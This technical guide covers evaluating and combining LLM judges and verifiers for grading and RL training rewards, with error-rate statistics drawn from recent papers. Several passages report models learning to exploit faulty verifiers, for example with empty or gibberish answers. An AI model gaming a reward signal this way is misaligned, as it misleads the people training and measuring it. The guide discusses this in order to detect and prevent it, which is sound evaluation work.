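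Rule checkers reject many right answers but accept few wrong ones, so some teams use a model verifier to review only the rejections. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how many right answers such a review could recover. They had two language models re-mark 226,000 answers that a widely used rule checker had rejected. Both models accepted 38.5% of them, and a manual check of 200 of these accepted answers found one mistake.

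GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all score zero, so a checker that rejects right answers wastes training questions. At one point early in training, the rule checker found no right answer in about half of the groups of eight answers, while the language models found none in about 35%, so the checker was wasting about 15% of the questions.

TinyV is a small verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, that checks only answers the rule checker has rejected and returns "true" or "false" without written reasoning. Xu and colleagues trained two models with and without TinyV and tested them on four sets of mathematics problems.

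| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rule checker only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule checker only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Average of the other three | 49.5% | 49.7% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

TinyV added 2.6 and 2.8 points on average and increased the time per training step by 6%. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set that Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to check. On the other three sets, the gains were only 0.2 and 1.6 points. These may be slight underestimates, because a rule checker also marked those tests. But the rule checker was known to reject right answers to the training questions, so TinyV would probably help less when training on an ordinary set of questions.

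The combination that Huang and colleagues tested added 2.3 points on six standard tests, but increased training time by 25.7%. Their reviewer writes out its reasoning before each verdict, which probably explains much of the extra time. Xu and colleagues tried a reasoning version of TinyV and found it too slow to be practical. The review helped more where the rule checker was weaker. The gain was 3.6 points on general science questions, where the checker accepted only 47% of right answers.

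### Why reviewing rejections adds false positives

The reviewer can turn a rejection into an acceptance, but never the reverse. Suppose it accepts a share u of the wrong answers it sees and a share v of the right ones. The error rates of the combined judge are then

new FPR = FPR + (1 − FPR)u

new FNR = FNR(1 − v)

The false negative rate can only fall and the false positive rate can only rise.

In Huang and colleagues' data, about 17% of the answers Math-Verify rejected were right, so 1,000 rejections would include 170 right answers and 830 wrong ones. Their reviewer accepted 49% of the right answers, which would be 83 of the 170. Its precision was 0.68, so it would also accept about 39 wrong ones. Adding the reviewer therefore lowers the false negative rate from 7% to 3.6% but raises the false positive rate from almost zero to about 5%.

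By this estimate, J falls from 0.93 to 0.92, yet the model trained with the reviewer did better. One likely reason is that the theory of J assumes random errors, while rule checkers tend to fail on several answers to the same question. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures within groups of eight answers, although question difficulty may explain part of it. If the reference has an unusual form, the checker may reject every right answer in the group, and the model then learns nothing from that question. A reviewer that accepts some of those answers lets the model learn from it.

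The new false positives are more dangerous if a model can learn to trigger them. A rule checker rejects answers such as a lone brace or a line of gibberish, so they all go to the reviewer. Huang and colleagues' model learned to exploit a trained verifier in this reviewing role. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported, so a team considering it should first test it on empty and meaningless answers.

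Other designs give the reviewer less influence. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which a small verifier reads about 10% of the rule checker's rejections to estimate its false negative rate, and the training program uses this estimate to correct all the rewards. With real verifiers, this added 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule checker alone. Another design uses a model that scores individual steps of reasoning, but only when every answer in a group has failed. This avoided the exploitation that occurred when the same kind of model supplied the reward throughout.

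Unit tests accept wrong programs more often than they reject correct ones, so the reviewer should check the programs that pass rather than those that fail. The reviewer can then remove false positives but not add them, though it may reject some correct programs.

### Accepting matches and investigating mismatches

The same approach works for factual questions, where a right answer may be missing from the list of references. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, examined the verdicts of a language model that compared 624 answers with such lists. The model accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 right ones, mostly because the references were incomplete. Rechecking only the rejections could therefore fix up to 66 of the 71 mistakes.

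Suppose the judge accepted 400 of the 624 answers, of which 395 were right. The 224 rejected answers would include 66 right ones and 158 wrong ones, so the judge would have made 71 mistakes: 5 wrong answers accepted and 66 right answers rejected. If a second judge, given retrieved facts, rechecks the rejected answers and accepts 70% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, it fixes 46 mistakes and adds 16, which reduces the total to 41. The second check would add more mistakes than it fixed if it accepted more than about 29% of the wrong answers.

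The second judge needs access to the facts. Feng and colleagues studied 26 answers that the dataset labelled wrong but people found to be right. Judges given only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, while judges given retrieved facts gave them average scores between 0.65 and 0.78.

FactForm, the grader that Feng and colleagues built from these results, searches Wikipedia using only the question, so a wrong answer can't steer the search towards passages that seem to support it. A language model then fills in a short form, and a program turns the entries into a score. An answer that matches a reference gets full credit unless it also contains a false statement about what the question asks. If the answer doesn't match, FactForm judges it by the retrieved facts, and the model uses its own knowledge only if those facts don't settle the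 question.

Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on 998 new answers. People labelled 400 of these after looking up the facts themselves. The table compares FactForm with the best of eight conventional graders.

| Grader | Average score given to wrong answers | Average score withheld from right answers | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with references only | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
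| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm is more accurate overall, but it gives wrong answers nearly three times as much credit. That trade-off is reasonable for measuring a model. Using FactForm as a training reward would be riskier, because a model might learn which wrong answers earn credit.

Retrieved facts would also do less for Abigail's lease, because the second judge would still have to calculate the expense itself.

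### References that the judge writes

A team without a reference can ask the judge to answer the question first and then use that answer as the reference. This adds no outside information, and the average benefit is small. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, 11 judges chose the better of two responses 72.3% of the time without a reference and 73.3% of the time with one they had written. The margins of error overlap. Nearly all the gain came from a dataset of deliberately misleading pairs, where accuracy rose from 61.7% to 66.7%. On the other four datasets, the average change was almost zero.

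An average can also hide opposite effects on different questions. GPT-4o's own references made it a worse judge on questions it could not answer, but the full results from Krumdick and colleagues show that they made it a better judge on questions it could. The table gives kappas for choosing between two answers.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, own reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, own reference |
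|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

All five judges did better with their own reference, but only on questions they could answer. The paper's text describes GPT-4o's kappa as falling from 0.86 to 0.16, but those figures come from different sets of questions. With an expert's reference, GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it could not answer was 0.83. The pattern was less clear when judges graded one answer at a time, and two scored slightly higher with their own reference even on questions they could not answer.

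A self-written reference may help because the judge produces it before reading the answer, so a persuasive mistake in the answer can't influence the reference. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested such references with 11 judges. Without them, the judges accepted too many answers, and their ability to answer a question only weakly predicted how well they judged other models' answers to it. When the judges used their own answers as references, the correlation between the two abilities, after controlling for whether the judged answer was right, rose by about 0.35 on average.

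A judge's own test score helps predict whether it will judge better with references it writes itself. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, self-written references worked better than ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that answered more than about half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other datasets.

In RevisEval, a model revises the response, and the judge uses the revised version as a reference for the original. Because this reference is adapted to the response, it should lead to fewer of the wrong complaints that reference summaries caused in FRANK. But the revised version may keep the response's mistakes. If a response gives Abigail's expense as $10,500 and the reviser overlooks the April start date, the $10,500 will remain in the reference. It would be safer to start from a verified answer and adapt only its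 wording and level of detail.

### Occasional checks during training

A model that trains on its own majority vote can collapse because nothing outside the model corrects a wrong majority. Gupta and Joshi describe several ways to add outside information without a full answer key.

One method requires a proof of the majority answer. A program translates the problem and the answer into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and a successful proof confirms the answer. In one experiment, a model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine tests, compared with 35.56 for the same model trained on true rewards. Two other models gave similar results. But Lean checks only the translated statement, which may differ from the original problem. In one system that translates answers this way, 15.5% of the confirmed answers were wrong.

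The team can also get reference answers for some of the problems. In another experiment, references for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random. This makes sense because a reference that agrees with the majority vote only confirms the answer the model already rewards. If the majority is right on 70% of problems, 70% of randomly chosen references will change nothing. Wrong majorities are hard to find, since a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

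Even an unreliable check can help if it only adjusts the vote. In the earlier lease example, $3,000 became the reference with two votes out of ten, while $7,875 had one. If the calculation behind $7,875 passes a check by computer code, and passing makes an answer count as three votes, $7,875 wins. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, such weighting beat plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and test, although only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed the check were right. Discarding every answer that failed the check made results worse, probably because the check was too unreliable to decide alone.

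A judge with an exploitable error needs more frequent correction. In one set of experiments, using a trusted judge on every tenth training step let models that would have stalled keep improving slowly. Preventing collapse required using the trusted judge on every second step, and even then the models kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty judge.

### Panels that share mistakes

If judges made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote among them would be far more accurate than any one of them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine language models from seven developers. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the most common answer among 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On three other datasets, the panel did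 worse than its best member by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth from the average correlation φ between two judges' errors. This is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. For k judges,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five such judges are equivalent to about 1.95, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

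Unanimous verdicts are much weaker evidence than they seem. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong if the judges' errors had been independent.

Part of the correlation may come from the choice of items. A third were the ones people disagreed on most, so some shared "errors" could be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the panel was worth only 1.99 votes on RewardBench, where the labels are less open to dispute.

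Choosing judges from different developers did not solve the problem. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) similarly found that ten openly available judges were worth only 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

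Changing how the votes were counted improved the accuracy of Kohli's panel only slightly. Even with weights set using gold labels, the most reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Better counting may sometimes help, since Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which a method that allows for shared errors beat majority voting on most tests.

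Rao and Callison-Burch tested a cascade, a cheaper arrangement in which a typed decision model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. Cascades often matched the accuracy of the best language model judge at less than half the cost. But with inexpensive language models as the second stage, they were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the test answers. The language models repeated most of the decision model's confident mistakes, and a cascade never passes those cases on.

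A panel can still help a team that doesn't know which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel's 72.0% was 4.5 points better than choosing one at random. The panel was less reliable when its judges disagreed, and the majority was right on only 63.1% of those items. A team could send them to an expert, although they made up 68% of this difficult set.

If every judge on a panel has the same reference, a mistake in it could mislead them all, so the panel would be a poor check on the reference. The team could have some judges work without it. If those judges independently agree on an answer that differs from the reference, someone should check the reference.

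### Choosing a combination

A team can compare possible second checks on a sample of answers with gold labels. Suppose a rule-based checker grades 500 answers to accounting questions, of which 300 are right and 200 are wrong. It rejects 40 of the right answers and accepts 2 of the wrong ones. A second check should therefore concentrate on the 238 rejected answers, of which 40 are right and 198 are wrong.

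| Second check | Right answers recovered | Wrong answers accepted | Fall in total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model with the same question and reference | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| The same model with IFRS 16 and a calculator | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| An accountant | 39 | 1 | 38 |

1. Count the first judge's false positives and false negatives separately, and review the verdicts that contain most of the mistakes.
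2. Look for a second check that has something the first lacked, such as a source, a tool or an expert. If only another model is available, measure how often it repeats the first judge's mistakes before paying for it.
3. Test the second check on the verdicts it will actually review. Its accuracy on all 500 answers would mostly reflect easy cases that the rule checker already handles.
4. Run the second check alone on the whole sample too. If it does as well as the combination, the first stage is useful only for saving money.
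5. Before training with the combination, try empty answers, gibberish and confident wrong answers. Give false positives more weight than the last column does, because a model may learn to produce them.

For a test of a few hundred answers, the accountant is probably worth the expense. A training run can produce millions of answers, so the team would have to use the model with the standard and the calculator, and have the accountant check a random sample of the answers the model accepts.

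## Measuring the judge before and during use

A judge's error rates depend on the questions and on the model whose answers it grades, so published test results are only a rough guide. A team has to measure the judge on outputs from its own system. Gold labels from experts are the expensive part, but some faults can be detected without them.

### Tests that need no gold labels

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to narrow down candidate judges before experts spend time on them. The paper applies it to judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. An early step checks for scores that are missing, outside the permitted range or always the same. The checks also showed that some of the coach's responses had been cut off, and that one judge flagged invented facts where no other judge did. These checks can rule a judge out, but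 they can't show that it is accurate, because judges can share mistakes.

Control answers, whose correct scores are known in advance, are another easy way to test a judge. In the German law benchmark, the model solutions scored 100 and solutions to the wrong case scored 0, so expert legal prose full of citations earned no points by itself. Al Zubaer and colleagues also submitted an answer for each case that only repeated the facts. These answers scored 0 too, so using the right names and events was not enough to earn points.

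Al Zubaer and colleagues point out that these controls test the judges only at the two ends of the scale. The judges had the model solution in front of them, so recognizing a copy of it took no legal judgement. Real answers fall in between, where the judges disagreed. Their average scores for Claude Opus 5's opinions were 70, 74 and 90, but their averages for each of the four weakest models were within 5 points of each other.

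A team can edit a reference answer to create controls for the middle of the scale. For Abigail's lease, an answer that gives the $7,875 expense but leaves out the $4,875 accrual should get the partial credit set in the marking scheme. An answer that reaches both figures by counting months should get full marks.

| Test | Result to expect | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the reference | More mistakes, mainly on questions the judge can't answer | The judge ignores the reference or doesn't need it |
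| Replace the reference with another question's | The judge rejects answers it had accepted, or reports the mismatch | It is grading from its own knowledge, as GPT-4o often did with swapped references |
| Submit the reference as the answer | Full marks | A fault in answer extraction, formatting or the rubric |
| Submit another question's reference | Rejection | The judge rewards style or length |
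| Submit the question as the answer | Rejection | The judge rewards familiar words |
| Submit the reference with one key figure changed | Rejection | The judge compares too loosely |
| Show two answers in both orders | The same winner | Position or chance is deciding the verdict |

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, extended the last test. They had 13 models compare pairs drawn from six answers to each of 650 questions, with each pair shown in both orders, and also checked whether the preferences formed a consistent ranking. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A fails this check. Across the 13 models, consistency correlated strongly (0.79 to 0.89) with accuracy on two sets of labelled comparisons. But a judge that always chose the longer answer would pass both checks, so consistency is better for comparing candidate judges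 than for estimating how often a judge is wrong.

Reliability statistics from educational testing can be misleading when applied to judges. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, calculated one of them, KR-20, for Claude Haiku 4.5 grading short science answers against ten-item checklists. KR-20 measures how consistently the items on a checklist separate good answers from bad ones. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the gold labels, which contain no errors, so it mostly reflected the answers rather than the judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu recommends also calculating any such statistic on the gold labels to see what a perfect judge would score.

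### Drawing and labelling a sample

The outputs to label should be a random sample from the system the judge will grade, on the kinds of questions that system will face in use. One answer to each of 200 questions is better than eight answers to each of 25, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on the same question. At the correlation of 0.53 that Gupta and Joshi cite, 200 answers to 25 questions would provide about as much information as 42 answers to different questions.

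If the team uses several answers per question, it should calculate its margins of error by resampling whole questions, as Zhu did. It should also count the cases where the judge returns no usable verdict. In Zhu's experiment, this happened with 30 of the 210 answers. All 30 came from three questions, so dropping them removed most of the evidence about those questions.

The experts should label the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team then calculates the false positive and false negative rates separately, because a single figure can hide a serious weakness. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 language models accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback.

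In the following invented example, a model answered 200 accounting questions, and experts found 80 answers right and 120 wrong. The judge also answered every question itself, so the team can separate the questions the judge can answer from those it can't. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge can answer | 8 of 60: 13% (7–24%) | 4 of 50: 8% (3–19%) |
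| Judge can't answer | 32 of 60: 53% (41–65%) | 9 of 30: 30% (17–48%) |
| All | 40 of 120: 33% (26–42%) | 13 of 80: 16% (10–26%) |

J is 0.79 on the questions the judge can answer and 0.17 on the others, where its verdicts are little better than guesses. The overall figure of 0.50 describes neither group, and it would change if next month's questions were harder, even if the judge behaved as before. For the questions the judge can't answer, the team should supply references or have experts grade the outputs.

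Another difficulty is that a strong model gives few wrong answers on which to measure the judge's false positive rate. If the model were right 90% of the time, a random sample of 200 answers would include only about 20 wrong ones. If the judge accepted 7 of those, its false positive rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. The team can label extra answers to hard questions, where mistakes are more common, but should report the rates for those questions separately. To test a monitor, the team can similarly plant harmful runs.

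### How errors distort a score

Write s for the share of answers that are right and a for the share the judge accepts. The accepted share equals the average reward in training, s(1 − FNR) + (1 − s)FPR, which simplifies to

a = FPR + J × s

The table applies this to the two judges in the MATH-500 study that Gupta and Joshi cite.

| Judge | False positive rate | False negative rate | Score of a model that is right 40% of the time | Score of a model that is right 90% of the time |
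|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 54% | 79% |
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 36% | 81% |

The rule checker scores every model too low. The model verifier scores weak models too high, because they produce more wrong answers that it can accept, and strong models too low, because they produce more right answers that it can reject. These errors cancel out only for a model that is right about 67% of the time. If one laboratory uses the verifier and another uses the rule checker, their scores for the same model could differ by 18 points.

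Solving for s gives the corrected score:

s = (a − FPR) / J

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The correction dates from 1978 work on medical screening tests. It assumes that the judge has the same two error rates on the new answers as on the labelled ones, though the share of right answers may differ between the two sets.

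### How uncertain the corrected score is

If the judge in the accounting example grades 10,000 more answers from the same model and accepts 5,400, the error rates from the 200 labels give a corrected score of (0.54 − 0.333) / 0.504, or 41%. The margin-of-error formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues gives a 95% interval of 29% to 53%.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so having the judge grade a million answers would hardly narrow the interval. The labels leave the error rates uncertain by several percentage points, and dividing by a J of 0.5 doubles the effect.

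In this example, the team would have learned more by ignoring the judge and using the 200 labels alone. Experts found 80 of the 200 answers right, which is 40%, with an interval of 33% to 47%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. They assume that it is equally accurate on right and wrong answers and can grade an unlimited number of them. For a model that is right half the time, the corrected score is more precise than a score from the labels alone if the judge's accuracy is above about 85%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy has to reach about 93%.

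They also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval shorter than 10 points, but the judge there accepts 30% of answers and has a false positive rate of 30%. The corrected score is therefore zero, and the interval is shorter because it can't extend below that. Their test on real data is a better guide to interval width. They used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its rivals, and the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

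### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

The correction uses the 200 labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the share of labeled answers that were right, 40%, which is useful information if those answers are a random sample of the ones being scored.

Prediction-powered inference uses labelled answers to correct the judge's score on new ones. The judge accepted 107 of the 200 labelled answers, or 53.5%, but only 40% of the 200 were right, so it overrated the model by 13.5 points. Subtracting this from the judge's 54% on the 10,000 new answers gives an estimate of 40.5%. If the judge is poor, this estimate can be less precise than one from the labels alone, as *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) explains. The remedy is a weighted average of the two estimates, with a weight that depends on how closely the judge's verdicts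 follow the gold labels.

| Method | Estimated share of right answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 54% | 53–55% |
| Corrected with the judge's error rates | 41% | 29–53% |
| 200 gold labels alone | 40% | 33–47% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 40.5% | 34–47% |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 40% | 34–46% |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, but it is the only one clearly wrong. The weighted method is as precise as about 263 gold labels alone, so this judge's 10,000 verdicts add as much precision as about 63 more gold labels.

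However, prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge overrates the labelled answers and the new ones by the same amount. If the team had built its labelled set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the judge would have overrated that set by only 8.5 points, and subtracting this from 54% would have given about 45%. Correcting with the error rates would still have given 41%. In simulations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, correcting with the error rates was the only one of five methods that stayed accurate on average when the share of right answers differed between the labelled and new sets. A team with a fresh random sample should therefore use the weighted method, and a team with an older or deliberately balanced set should use the error rates.

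Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the model's score and the judge's two error rates together. Their method looks for the three values that make all the observed counts most probable. In the accounting example, it would maximize

67 log[s(1 − FNR)] + 13 log[s × FNR] + 40 log[(1 − s)FPR] + 80 log[(1 − s)(1 − FPR)] + 5,400 log[a] + 4,600 log[1 − a]

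where a is again FPR + J × s. The first four terms come from the labelled answers and the last two from the new ones. Shen and colleagues write the formula for the share of failures, but the method is the same.

The method's new step is to keep each error rate within a 75% credible interval calculated from the labelled answers (a range that has a 75% probability of containing the true rate). The judge rejected 13 of the 80 right answers, so the interval for that error rate is about 12% to 22%. These bounds stop the method from settling on implausible error rates when labels are scarce. But the true rate will fall outside a 75% interval about a quarter of the time, and the estimate is then biased.

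Shen and colleagues accept this bias because the estimates vary less. They report mean squared errors up to about 9% lower than comparable methods. A second version groups the answers by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. This reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest with few labels. Grouping probably helps because a single pair of error rates doesn't describe both easy and hard questions well, as in the accounting example. The method also assumes that both sets of answers are random samples from the same model.

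### How much labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many gold labels a judge can save. If the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then no method of combining its verdicts with those labels can be worth more than twice as many gold labels used alone.

Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 questions and the judge agrees with the gold labels on 90 of the answers. A judge that accepts every answer would reach that figure, but its verdicts would be useless. The best possible judge with the same agreement rate would reject all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Half of its rejections would be mistakes, and 100 gold labels combined with its verdicts would be as informative as 180 gold labels alone.

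The proof shows that when verdicts are right-or-wrong and a random sample is labeled, no unbiased method is more precise than weighted prediction-powered inference. A method is unbiased if its errors average out to zero. The method of Shen and colleagues can do better only because it allows some bias. Dorner and colleagues also proved a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the judge returns probabilities.

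Actual savings are usually smaller. On two common tests, MMLU and MT-Bench, judges saved less than half of the labels except when the strongest models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit doesn't apply to the accounting judge, because it agrees with the experts 73.5% of the time and the model is right only 40% of the time. Even so, its 200 labels were worth only 263.

The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each label worth up to four. A correct reference can make judging easier than answering, because the judge only has to compare two figures instead of working one out. The limit therefore matters most when a judge without references grades a model as good as itself, which is also when expert labels cost the most.

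### When experts disagree

All these methods treat the expert's label as correct. But people sometimes disagree because a question has more than one reasonable answer, as with the Thai bar exam essay. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that in such cases the usual way of collecting labels can lead a team to choose the wrong judge.

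Suppose 100 people judge whether a comment is toxic. Thirty think it clearly is, 30 think it clearly isn't, and 40 think either answer is reasonable. If they have to choose one answer, the 40 might all give the comment the benefit of the doubt. Then 70 people choose "not toxic", and that becomes the gold label. If people can instead select every answer they consider reasonable, 70 include "toxic". A website that removes comments when at least half of people consider "toxic" a reasonable answer would keep this one under the first method and remove it under the second.

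This also affects which judge is chosen. A judge that outputs "toxic" whenever both answers are reasonable is marked wrong on this comment under the gold label, although it may interpret the comment exactly as people do. Another judge may score higher only because it resolves doubtful cases the same way as the people who supplied the labels.

Guerdan and colleagues separate three reasons why labels vary: people interpret the item differently, make careless mistakes, and have different habits when forced to choose. In their model, mistakes and habits on a given item don't depend on who is answering. This is a simplification, since some people are surely more cautious than others.

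*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* compares the usual method of selecting a judge with one that allows for several reasonable answers. In the first experiment, five language models rated comments for toxicity, and the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by the other method. The final version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and the largest gap it reports is 31%.

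More labels of the same kind would not solve this problem, because prediction-powered inference would only estimate more precisely how people answer when forced to choose. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting people select several answers, or adding a "maybe" option with instructions to use it when both answers are reasonable. In the lease example, experts might disagree about whether an answer that omits the accrual is right. The team can settle that with a rule, and then one gold label is enough. Where no rule would be fair, the team should compare the judge with the range of expert opinion.

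Showing the same expert some items twice is also worthwhile, because a judge can't be expected to agree with experts more often than the experts agree with themselves. Feng, Wang and colleagues found that about a third of people's preferences on the more complex comparisons in their set were inconsistent when the order of the answers changed.

### When to measure again

A judge's error rates can change when the model it evaluates changes, even if the judge stays the same. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a judge caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a much stronger model's. Suppose a team measured its judge on the weak model, found a false positive rate of 32% and a false negative rate of 10%, and then switched to a stronger model that is right 60% of the time. If the false positive rate rises to 83% and the false negative rate stays at 10%, the judge accepts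 about 87% of the answers. Correcting this with the old rates gives (0.87 − 0.32) / 0.58, or about 95%, which is further from the true 60% than the uncorrected score.

Comparing models is risky for the same reason. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and uses its own answers as references. It grades two models that are also right on those 80. One gets 5 of the remaining 20 right, and the other gets 15. The weaker model shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, so it scores 95, while the better model shares only 5 and scores 85. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge used this way ranks all such models in reverse order. The team therefore needs labelled answers from each model it compares.

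Two sets of labelled answers help the team tell whether the judge or the outputs have changed. The team can keep one set fixed and run the judge on it regularly. If the verdicts shift by more than they normally vary between runs, the judge has changed, perhaps because its provider updated the model. The other set should be a fresh sample from the current system, which experts label whenever the judged model, its instructions or the mix of questions changes. If the judge's error rates rise on the fresh sample while its verdicts on the fixed set stay the same, the outputs have become harder to judge, and the team should stop using the old correction.
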